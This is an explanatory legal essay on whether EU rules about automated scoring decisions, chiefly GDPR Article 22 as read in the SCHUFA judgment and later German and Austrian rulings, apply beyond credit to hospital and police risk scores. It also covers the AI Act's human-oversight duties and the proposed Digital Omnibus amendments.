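# Do legal rules about AI decisions in credit, hiring and welfare carry over to medicine and policing?

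## What does it mean for a ruling about one kind of AI decision to govern another?

Banks, employers, welfare offices, hospitals and police forces use software that gives people risk scores, which are numbers or categories meant to predict something about a person, such as default, illness or reoffending. Courts and regulators worked out much of the law on these scores in disputes about credit, jobs, teaching and welfare benefits. How much of that law applies to a patient, or to someone the police have noticed, is much less settled.

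Suppose a lender, a hospital and a police force each use a system that scores people from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the predicted event is more likely. Each system gives someone a score of 0.8. The lender refuses an applicant a loan. The hospital's system flags a patient as deteriorating, which should bring a nurse to her bed. The police system flags a man, and an officer stops him. The three programs could share most of their code, but their mistakes do different harm. The applicant can try another lender. The patient benefits from a correct flag, and the error that threatens her is mainly a score that is too low, which leaves her without a visit. The man immediately loses some liberty that nobody can give back, and he may never learn that a score led to the stop.

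### Four questions behind any rule

A legislature, court or regulator that writes a rule on AI decisions has to settle what counts as a decision, who made it, what reasons the decision-maker must give, and what human review is enough.

The lender's refusal is plainly a decision. The two flags are harder to classify because a nurse or an officer, not the software, acts on the number. Public bodies have used that human step as a defence. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024), a study of automation in European migration and asylum offices, describes a "visa streaming" tool that the UK Home Office ran from 2015 to 2020. The tool sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials looked harder at people in the higher levels. When two civil society organisations challenged it, the Home Office answered that the tool only allocated applications and did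 not decide them. It withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing, so no judge ruled on that defence. In Palmiotto's other example, the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, the software did not take the final decision either, but its risk assessments led to accusations that drove thousands of families into debt, and the authorities placed more than a thousand children in care.

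Who made the decision is a separate question. A credit bureau may compute the 0.8 score while a bank refuses the loan, and a manufacturer may build the ward software that a hospital runs. The answer determines whom the affected person can sue and who has to explain the decision.

The law may require no reasons, a general description of how the system works, or an explanation of why a particular person got a score of 0.8. Requirements for human review vary similarly. A clerk who countersigns every refusal without examining it provides no check, so lawyers speak of "meaningful human involvement", meaning review by a person with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. Time alone is enough to distinguish the three settings, since a loan officer can spend an afternoon on a file and a police officer may have seconds.

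### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's main answer to these questions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A simple scoring formula is enough; the software need not be AI in any strong sense. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, Palmiotto reports that Europe's data protection authorities read it as a general prohibition, which an organisation must respect even if nobody objects.

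An organisation may still take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, which can vary by country and field.

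Another limit affects the hospital more than the lender. Even under an exception, the GDPR bars solely automated decisions based on special categories of data, which include health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law in the substantial public interest allows it, and suitable safeguards are in place. A lender can do without health data, but a system that predicts patients' deterioration on a ward depends almost entirely on it.

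Articles 13 and 15, rather than Article 22, contain the duty to give reasons. They entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and its likely consequences. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, goes further and mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached. But the preamble is not binding as the articles are, and scholars argued at length over whether the GDPR contains a right to an individual explanation.

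Palmiotto's main objection concerns the word "solely". Most systems in use sort, rank or advise, and a person then acts. Read literally, the rule excludes the hospital's and the police's flags because the nurse and the officer are involved, and it excludes a loan refusal if a loan officer glances at the screen first. The European Court of Justice narrowed this exception in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be the decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

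The 2016 wording of Article 22 is still the law, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, described the package's changes to Article 22 as a move away from the general ban. Governments seem to have resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, found that a compromise text the member states were discussing appeared to have dropped the redesign of Article 22. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own, White reported that month in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

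### The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems rather than decisions. It requires testing, documentation and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk because of their use, whether or not a person makes the final decision. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), Annex III lists stand-alone uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety legislation, including medical devices. The lender's score falls under Annex III, and the police flag probably does too. The ward system will often fall under Annex I, provided it counts as a medical device that needs approval from an outside body.

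The Act divides the work between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Article 14 is about design. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is running. Those people must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
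- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

These measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use, so a regulator could require different measures from a bank and a hospital ward under the same article.

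The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the organisation that uses the system, the deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when such a system makes decisions about them or assists in making them. Because this duty includes systems that only assist, it covers advisory tools that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. For the police, the EU's separate policing directive determines what people are told.

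The split between the two groups may not suit the problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce in court. The objection is strong for hospital wards and street policing, where the deployer controls workload and time pressure.

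Neither article applies yet. Both were due to bind Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), came into force six days earlier. It moves the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The law's preamble attributes the delay to technical standards that were not ready and member states that were slow to set up supervisory authorities. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*.

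The European Union's exemption for older systems may matter as much as the dates. If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Under the preamble, the exemption attaches to the type and model, so a lender could buy a new copy of an old scoring product in 2029 and have no duties under Articles 14 or 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The oversight rules will therefore cover an unchanged police system by that date but may never apply to an unchanged credit score.

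### How an answer moves from one field to another

A ruling about one kind of AI decision governs another most simply when a general statute covers both. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to banks and hospitals alike, and Palmiotto notes that it makes no difference whether the decision-maker is public or private. When the European Court of Justice interprets the word "decision" in a dispute about a bank, that interpretation holds wherever the article applies, without any need for analogy. But general statutes tend to have gaps and exceptions for particular fields. When the police process data to fight crime, a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, applies instead of the GDPR. The AI Act does cover the police, but some of its requirements are looser for them. At least two qualified people must confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition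 on camera footage, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement as disproportionate. Banks also get an accommodation, since they satisfy the duty to monitor their systems by complying with the governance rules of financial services law.

When no single legal text covers both fields, lawyers argue by analogy from precedent. This is common in the United States, which has separate statutes for credit, employment and health care. A patient's lawyer there might cite a ruling about teachers or welfare claimants, and the court would then have to decide whether the reasons behind that ruling also apply to a hospital.

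Regulators' guidance is a third route, and it often gives a rule its working meaning before any court has interpreted it. The reading of Article 22 as a prohibition comes from guidelines by the Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, and its successor endorsed them in 2018. Under the same guidelines, "legal effects" are effects on a person's legal rights, legal status or rights under a contract. The Working Party wrote the guidelines for every field, so a hospital's lawyer will consult them just as a bank's will. But guidance does not bind courts, and the authority that issued it can revise it without a parliamentary vote.

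Finally, legislators copy text from one law into another. A 1995 directive already contained a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The GDPR adopted it with few changes as Article 22, and Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive contains a similar prohibition. Rules usually change when they are copied. Palmiotto finds that the police version has lower standards of transparency and weaker individual rights. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with its own section, under which a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Similarly, the amending law of 2026 takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach and instructs the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028.

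When one legal system copies wording from another, the case law on that wording does not automatically carry over. British courts may have regard to European judgments given since the end of 2020, but those judgments do not bind them, even on wording the two systems still share.

### Following a ruling and distinguishing it

A court follows a precedent when it accepts that the reason that decided the earlier case also decides the new one. It distinguishes a precedent when it accepts the earlier ruling as correct but holds that it does not apply to the new case, because the facts differ in a way that mattered to the reasoning. Distinguishing leaves the old ruling in force for cases like the original, while overruling, which only a court of sufficient rank can do, abolishes it.

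Suppose a court ruled that the lender's score of 0.8 was itself a decision because loan officers refused almost everyone who scored that high, and the man whom the police stopped now relies on that ruling. If police officers stop almost everyone the system flags, the same reason applies and the court should follow the ruling. If they watch each flagged person for a while and stop only one in ten, the police can fairly say that the officer made the decision. They cannot avoid the ruling merely by saying that they are not a bank, because a difference between two fields matters only if it bears on the reason for the first ruling.

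How far a ruling carries over therefore depends largely on how broadly the court states its reason. A reason about "a credit score on which banks rely" covers little beyond lending, while one about "a number that largely settles what happens to a person" also covers medicine and policing. Judges have real freedom here, and two competent courts can read the same judgment differently, one narrowly and the other broadly. In medicine and policing, the most likely grounds for a narrow reading are that nobody can undo the decision, that one side knows far more than the other, or that someone has to act at once. Each of these can also be an argument for more protection.

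Legal systems differ in how far a ruling binds. When the European Court of Justice interprets a provision, its interpretation binds the courts of every member state, and a national court that doubts whether it fits a hospital can refer the question to the Court. A ruling by one American state's supreme court on that state's law binds the courts of that state and is only persuasive elsewhere. American courts also have a test that was general from the start. To decide what due process requires, meaning the fair procedure that the Constitution guarantees before the state takes life, liberty or property, they often use the Mathews balancing test, which weighs the private interest, the risk of error and the government's interest. The same test can apply to different kinds of decision with different weights, so that a benefits claimant gets a hearing before the decision but a person stopped by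 police on the street does not.

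## What did Europe's top court decide about credit scores, and has the ruling held outside lending?

The determining-role test comes from a dispute over a refused loan. The lender had received information from SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau that says it stores data on about 68 million people. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), describes this as nearly the whole adult population. Germans regularly undergo a credit check when they open a current account or sign a mobile phone contract. SCHUFA scores a person by grouping her with people who have similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did.

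### The refused loan and the three conditions

The European Court of Justice (CJEU) decided *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, on 7 December 2023. A lender had turned down a woman, whom the Court called OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors behind the score or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

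OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The Court held that the article applies only if three conditions are met. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

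The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly. Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", and the Court concluded that the word could also cover the result of a calculation. The Court dealt with the condition on automation in one paragraph, since everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring met the GDPR's definition of profiling. On the decision's effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' factual finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

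The Court treated the score itself as the decision. Nobody takes part in calculating a score, so that decision is "solely" automated even if a loan officer is involved in the refusal, which would not be the case on a literal reading. The officer's independence now matters only to the condition on effects, where the question is how heavily the bank relies on the score.

The Court worded the test in two ways. In its reasoning, a score counts as a decision when it "plays a determining role in the granting of credit". Its formal answer covers a score on which a third party "draws strongly" to establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship. A later court could confine the ruling by stressing the contract or extend it by stressing the determining role. Neither version sets a threshold. It is enough that a poor score leads to refusal in almost all cases, but the judgment gives no guidance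 on a bank that follows the score seven times out of ten.

### The gap in protection

The CJEU supported its reading by considering what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The woman could not then demand an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, the bureau that calculated the score, because SCHUFA would not have taken an automated decision. She could ask the lender, but a lender generally does not know how the bureau arrived at the score. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

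The Court confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. The bureau's scoring is therefore unlawful where it plays a determining role, unless one of the article's exceptions applies. In Germany, the possible exception was authorisation by law, in section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which permits scoring under certain conditions. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that section 31 was sufficient, because it regulates only the use of a score and not its creation. The CJEU left that question to them, but said that any such law must contain safeguards against error and discrimination and cannot fix in advance how the interests of bureaus and consumers balance out.

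### What explanation a person can demand

The SCHUFA judgment established whom a person could ask for an explanation, but not how much the bureau had to tell her. The Court addressed that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer a mobile contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer won an order requiring the bureau to explain the assessment. A dispute followed over whether it had complied, and the administrative court in Vienna asked the CJEU what would count as a sufficient explanation.

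The Court held that the customer could require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the bureau had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough. One acceptable approach might be to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the outcome. The Court reasoned that people cannot use their Article 22 rights to state their view and contest a decision if they do not understand it. It therefore found a right to an explanation in Article 15, which is binding, and this made the old argument about the non-binding Recital 71 much less important.

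The judgment also removed trade secrecy as a complete defence. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a general exclusion like Austria's, under which a business secret normally defeated the right of access.

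None of this reasoning depends on credit, so it applies wherever someone makes a decision that falls under Article 22. The ten euros at stake are a weaker guide to how small a refusal can be and still affect a person significantly. The Court did not have to rule on that, because the dispute was about the content of the explanation and the earlier Austrian proceedings had already treated the refusal as an automated decision.

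### Resistance in the German courts

German courts disagreed about how to apply the test even in credit scoring, where it originated. Some trial judges applied it generously. In 2025 a Bavarian court ordered a credit bureau to state, for each stored item of data, what the claimant's score would have been without it. Other judges held that a score was not a decision if the bank received it as one criterion among several and kept real discretion, and that a merely possible influence on the bank was not enough.

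The higher regional court in Bamberg was stricter still. According to the editors' summary of OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), Article 22 applies only where the automated decision has direct legal effect and no third party steps in to decide for itself. That is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment, in which a lender always took the final step. In September 2026 the law professor Janal (2026) wrote in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that most German civil courts had carried on with business as usual, keeping their old position and finding new arguments for it.

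The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on four such cases on 21 October 2026. In the leading case, a man had received a letter from SCHUFA in October 2023 listing the scores about him that it had sent to its customers over the previous twelve months. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, by the lawyer Pfitzer (2026), the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent for enquiries from the same bank, and the letter did not explain why. The trial court in Chemnitz dismissed his claim to an explanation. The higher regional court in Dresden allowed it in part, and SCHUFA appealed.

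SCHUFA formally won, as the federal judges set aside the orders against it and sent all four cases back to Dresden. They agreed with the CJEU that calculating a score is itself a decision and that SCHUFA's method is fully automated. But unlike the Dresden court, they thought it mattered whether the score had actually harmed the man. In their view, a score affects a person significantly only if a third party relies mainly on it in deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", which it says it shows only to the person concerned. If that is true, nobody is entitled to an explanation of the base score.

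A claimant would normally have to prove that the score determined the bank's decision, which he can hardly do from outside the bank. The judges therefore presume that it did if the claimant shows that the bureau sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliate, took an adverse decision about a contract at around the same time. The bureau then has to cast doubt on the connection. The court derived this from the EU principle of effectiveness, under which national procedure must not make EU rights useless in practice. It expressly rejected the stricter standards of six higher courts, in Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich, Nuremberg and Stuttgart.

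The bureau also argued that banking law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves. The court replied that this duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice. Doctors and police officers also have duties to exercise their own judgement, and the court's reply could be used against a similar argument about them.

Where the presumption holds, the explanation must be substantial. The 2023 letter had rated each type of data on a scale from "++" downwards. According to Pfitzer, the court required SCHUFA to explain how it arrives at those ratings and weighs the types of data against one another, and to address obvious oddities such as widely differing scores. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports from the written reasons that the judges rejected the general claim that such an explanation would reveal a protected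 algorithm. However, they did not go beyond *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and the bureau need not disclose the formula. The GDPR also does not entitle anyone to information on how scientifically sound a scoring model is.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but criticises the rest. A person who wants to know how the system rates her has no right to the fuller explanation until a loan or a flat has fallen through. Hubrig argues that this reduces a right of control over one's data to a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

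The objection has more force outside lending. The German presumption helps people who know that a company has turned them down. A loan applicant receives a refusal, but a patient who got no nurse visit because her score was low may not know that a visit was possible.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has also required an actual decision. In 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score, which it could do when deciding whether to let a customer buy on account or by instalments. The lower court thought it was enough that the score was generally decisive for such choices. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a specific decision about this man. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not create a presumption like the German one.

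### Germany's new scoring law

The SCHUFA judgment left German credit scoring without a secure legal basis, and the legislature has since tried to provide one. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026, a month after the Federal Court of Justice ruled on letters sent in 2023.

A German government draft of February 2024 contained an earlier version of the provision, according to Blasek's (2025) slides for a German conference on information technology law. It would have authorised scoring under the exception in Article 22 for decisions that national law permits. It would also have given people a right to learn which data the bureau had used, how it weighted the criteria that most influenced the score, how informative the score was and who had received it. The draft lapsed when that parliament ended, and the next governing parties took the subject up again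 in a bill to implement the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit.

Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, supported the bill's aim of restoring legal certainty but thought the bill failed to achieve it. It objected in particular to an absolute ban on using people's addresses. Section 31 had allowed a bureau to use address data if it also used other data and notified the person beforehand.

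The draft's history also helps explain the October outcome. The Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and to explain how informative the score was, in terms close to the 2024 draft. The federal judges found the wording of both requirements too vague for a court order and held that the GDPR gives no right to the second at all. A national statute can be more generous than the GDPR on such points, but only within its own subject. A hospital or public agency whose scores fell under Article 22 would need its own authorisation, a problem an Austrian agency had already faced in 2023.

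### Austria's scores for jobseekers

The clearest recorded case of the SCHUFA ruling being applied outside lending concerns unemployment. From 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system called AMAS to estimate jobseekers' prospects. Its use was to become mandatory for advisers on 1 January 2021.

AMAS calculated the probability that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain future period. Its inputs were:

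- age group, sex, group of countries of origin, and education;
- health impairments and duties of care for others;
- occupational group and previous career;
- the regional labour market, and how long the AMS had been dealing with the person.

The result placed each jobseeker in a group with high, medium or low prospects. Advisers were to use it as the starting point for a conversation and then settle on a support strategy.

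In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system from its planned starting date unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis by then. One of its grounds was Article 22. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but it thought the guidelines did not bind the AMS in a way outsiders could check, and that some advisers might simply adopt the score.

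The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on 18 December 2020, two weeks before compulsory use was due to begin. It held that Article 22 concerned only decisions made without any human intervention, and that AMAS gave information to advisers, who made the decisions themselves. The data protection authority had also argued that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court treated this as a question about how staff would later behave, separate from whether the system was lawful. The authority appealed.

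Austria's highest administrative court waited for the SCHUFA judgment, ruled two weeks after it, and applied the European Court's reasoning to the employment service (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). It held that calculating a jobseeker's score could itself be an automated decision if the score largely determined which group she was placed in and so affected her significantly. This could be the case even though an adviser had the final say, because the lender had the final say in the SCHUFA case too. The court added that a "possibly" purely formal separation between the calculation and the decision it shaped could not take the calculation outside Article 22.

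The Austrian judges extended the ruling further than their brief treatment of the point suggests. The CJEU's formal answer referred to a contract between the person and a third party, while the AMS was sorting people into groups for public support. The CJEU had also worried that a bureau and a bank could each refer the person to the other for an explanation. In Austria a single organisation both calculated the score and acted on it, so people could have asked it for an explanation in any case. The judges still applied the determining-role test. They evidently thought the weight of the score was what mattered, and saw the three-party arrangement as a feature of lending.

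The court accepted that the Employment Service Act allowed the AMS to process jobseekers' data, including health data, to assess their prospects. But the judges found nothing in the Act that authorised automated decisions with the safeguards Article 22 requires. If the score had a determining role, AMAS was therefore unlawful unless it had some other sufficiently clear legal basis.

The judges did not settle whether AMAS was decisive. The lower court had found that guidelines and training kept advisers from adopting scores unquestioningly. The judges held that this might show that the grouping did not rest solely on AMAS, but did not rule out that AMAS was decisive. They sent the case back for findings on which other factors advisers considered, how much weight those factors had, and how staff were meant to use the result.

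On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court cleared AMAS for a second time, now under the stricter test. It found that advisers had real power to depart from the score. The facts in the case that support this conclusion are specific:

- The score opened a conversation in which adviser and jobseeker were to assess her prospects together.
- The adviser made the final assignment to a group, under a guideline that was compulsory within the AMS.
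- The adviser had to put on record a jobseeker's differing view of her own prospects.
- The AMS had trained its advisers, and issued instructions to them, so that they would question the result.
- Advisers could learn things in conversation that the model ignored, such as motivation, addiction, debts and housing.

The last of these may be the most useful for other fields, because a reviewer who knows no more than the software has little reason to overrule it. An adviser who hears that a man has just lost his flat has information the software could not have used. A loan officer who sees only an application form and a score has less basis for disagreeing with the software.

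Guidelines and training, however, show only what the AMS intended advisers to do. The regulator worried that advisers short of time would follow the score anyway, and only records of how often they departed from it, and in which cases, could show whether they did. Experiments on human reviewers give some reason to take this worry seriously.

The case also shows that the determining-role test works differently depending on who invokes it. The Austrian regulator could challenge AMAS as a whole before its use became compulsory, and the courts asked how advisers would use the scores in general. But the mail-order customer who wanted an explanation had to point to a concrete decision about him. A regulator that inspects the system therefore helps someone harmed by an undisclosed score more than a personal right to an explanation does.

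### The objection to a broad extension

Hamburg's data protection authority quickly interpreted the SCHUFA ruling as applying well beyond credit. Businesses have pressed for a narrow interpretation. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data policy think tank within the law firm Hunton, has large companies among its members and objects to extending the ruling broadly.

The argument for restraint is practical. Companies buy automated assessments of many things, such as whether a payment looks fraudulent or an identity document looks genuine. If such an assessment becomes a prohibited decision whenever the buyer relies on it heavily, the supplier's legal position depends on conduct it may not be able to see. A bureau could sell the same score to a bank that refuses everyone below a fixed number and to another that reads each file with care, and it would need an exception under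 Article 22 only for the first. A supplier that cannot tell the two apart must either treat every score as a decision or risk breaching Article 22.

The uncertainty is real, and the German rulings have increased it for credit bureaus, which must now rebut a presumption about what happened inside another company. But it is less of a reason to confine the test to credit, because credit bureaus face it as much as anyone. A supplier can at least ask its customers how they use a score and limit that use by contract, which the person scored cannot do. Under Article 22, legislation may also authorise automated decisions, and Recital 71 expressly includes preventing fraud and tax evasion among the permitted purposes.

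The AMAS litigation also weakens the industry's objection. Applying the test in a new field required a court to find out how much the score mattered, and the employment service won once the court was satisfied that staff used their own judgement. An organisation that can prove the same has less to fear from the test than the objection implies.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would change Article 22, the provision on which all these rulings are based. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The proposed version would instead list the circumstances in which organisations may make such decisions. The grounds would stay the same, but the new text would add that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

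That addition would matter most to lenders, phone companies and others that make contracts with large numbers of consumers, because the availability of a human decision-maker would no longer count against them. It might also help credit bureaus. The exception covers a contract between the person and "a" data controller, so a bureau that has no contract with the consumer could argue that its score is necessary for the bank's contract. The proposal would help a public employment service less, because such a service does not normally deal with people by contract.

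The proposal would make more automated decisions lawful, but it would not redefine "decision". A score with a determining role would still count as one under the article, and the duty to explain it under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would remain.

The redesign is doubtful, since the member states' compromise text seemed to have dropped it and talks with the European Parliament have yet to begin. Until an amendment takes effect, courts will keep applying the current wording as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA.

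## Does the European credit-score ruling bind hospitals?

A German regulator answered yes on the day of the judgment, 7 December 2023. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's press release, *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), called the ruling "transferable to the use of many AI systems". Its examples were software that pre-sorts job applications and software that identifies suitable study patients for medical institutions. The office thought that the results, though they look like mere suggestions, count as decisions if they play a decisive role in what follows. To avoid that, whoever makes the final choice needs the expertise and time to scrutinise the suggestion and override it. The office admitted that this is hard to achieve, because people can often understand and influence an AI system's workings only during its development.

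The Hamburg commissioner's press release isn't legally binding, and its reasoning differs from the CJEU's. The commissioner stressed opacity, meaning criteria that the AI develops itself and that people can barely follow. The CJEU asked how heavily the recipient relies on the score. Many hospital wards use a chart that adds up points for pulse, breathing and temperature. If software does the adding and staff simply follow the total, the Court's test could apply, even though the chart is easy to understand. An opaque tool that doctors treat as one opinion among several would probably fall outside the test.

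The Court's interpretation of "decision" binds a court that hears a patient's claim. It remains open whether a hospital's score plays the same role as a credit score does in lending.

### Three hospital scores under the test

*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) is the fullest attempt to apply the judgment to medicine. She thinks the requirement of a decision is easy to meet. If a probability of repayment can be a decision, so can software's advice on whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial, even though a clinician chooses the participants. The requirement about the decision's effects is harder to meet because it depends on how much weight the clinician gives the advice. The answer differs between a deterioration alert, emergency triage and trial selection.

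A deterioration alert estimates, from data such as pulse and blood results, the chance that a patient will soon become much worse. When the score is high, a nurse checks the patient, and the nurse's findings determine the treatment. Even if nurses answer every alert, the alert decides only that the patient is checked, whereas in the credit case a poor score led to refusal of the loan.

The patient whose score stays low is closer to the refused borrower. Suppose the system flags 20 of 200 patients in a week on each of two wards, and nurses visit 19 of the 20. On the first ward, nurses still do their usual rounds and call a doctor for 15 unflagged patients. On the second, nurses have cut the rounds because they trust the system, and they call a doctor for no unflagged patients. Nurses follow 95 per cent of alerts on both wards, but only on the second does a low score largely determine that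 a patient gets no extra attention. Van Kolfschooten cites evidence of this kind of reliance from a study of mammogram reading, in which a significant number of clinicians failed to act when the computer missed an irregularity, and were reassured when it did not flag ambiguous images.

Emergency triage sorts arriving patients by how soon they need care. Software can propose a category, which a nurse confirms or changes. In a crowded department, the category may determine whether someone waits ten minutes or four hours. That difference is significant for a seriously ill patient, though not for one with a sprained ankle. If nurses confirm almost every category, triage software is the hospital use most like the SCHUFA case.

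A hospital can make an argument that the bank could not, because a nurse sees the patient in person. An Austrian court cleared the jobseekers' score in 2025 partly because advisers learned things in conversation that the model did not use. A nurse can likewise notice that a patient is grey and sweating, provided she has time to look at him, and can act on it if she has the authority to move him up the queue.

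Trial selection software searches medical records for patients who meet a study's criteria. Staff then choose from the list, and those chosen can still decline. But exclusion by the software may be final, because staff are unlikely to read the records of people it left out. The stakes depend on the trial. A cancer patient who has run out of standard treatments may lose her best remaining chance, while someone left out of a study of sleep habits loses almost nothing. Hamburg's example is therefore a strong case for the test in some trials and a weak one in others. Excluded patients will also rarely learn that the trial existed, which is a practical weakness of the example.

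The CJEU's formal answer concerned a score that a bureau sends to a third party, whereas a hospital usually runs the software itself. That difference might not exempt hospitals, because Austria's highest administrative court applied the test to an employment service that both calculated the score and acted on it. An outside company that supplies scores to a hospital may have duties of its own. The Irish law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*, named healthcare among the sectors where service providers could come under Article 22, though only if their customers rely strongly on what they provide.

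### Is the clinician in the bank's position?

Lawyers who read the ruling narrowly focus on the person who makes the final decision. According to Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, a commentary on bank lending, Article 22 does not apply if that person decides after real reflection. A clinician seems to fit that description better than a loan officer, because she has professional training, examines the patient and can order further tests. Van Kolfschooten accepts that healthcare professionals do not necessarily follow AI advice blindly, and that a software diagnosis is formally only advice.

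On the other side, she argues that automation bias affects clinicians too, and that if they trust the software's reading of a skin lesion more than their own, their involvement may not be meaningful. She also argues that the European legislature wanted the rule to prevent people from shifting responsibility for decisions to machines, which a doctor does by approving whatever the screen shows. She thinks courts will probably have to settle the question case by case.

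Claimants will need better evidence against a hospital than the Court had in SCHUFA, where the finding that banks refused almost everyone with too low a score was enough to show reliance. In medicine, a high rate of agreement proves less. If a triage system is accurate and the nurses are competent, they will agree most of the time even if no nurse ever looks at the software's proposal. A nurse who confirms 97 categories out of 100 may be judging each patient independently or accepting the proposals without checking them. A court could best distinguish the two by looking at which of the software's errors staff caught and which they missed. Records of assessments that nurses made before they saw the software's category would also help.

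The determining-role test depends on what doctors do in practice, so a legal duty to use their own judgement does not show that they use it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice drew the same distinction between duty and practice for banks in October 2026. Hospitals will point out that doctors who take advice from a computer still owe their patients a duty of care and can be sued for negligence. But fear of liability can even increase reliance on the software. Van Kolfschooten suggests that clinicians may not feel free to challenge an automated decision while it is unclear who is responsible for the result.

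### Health data and consent from people who are ill

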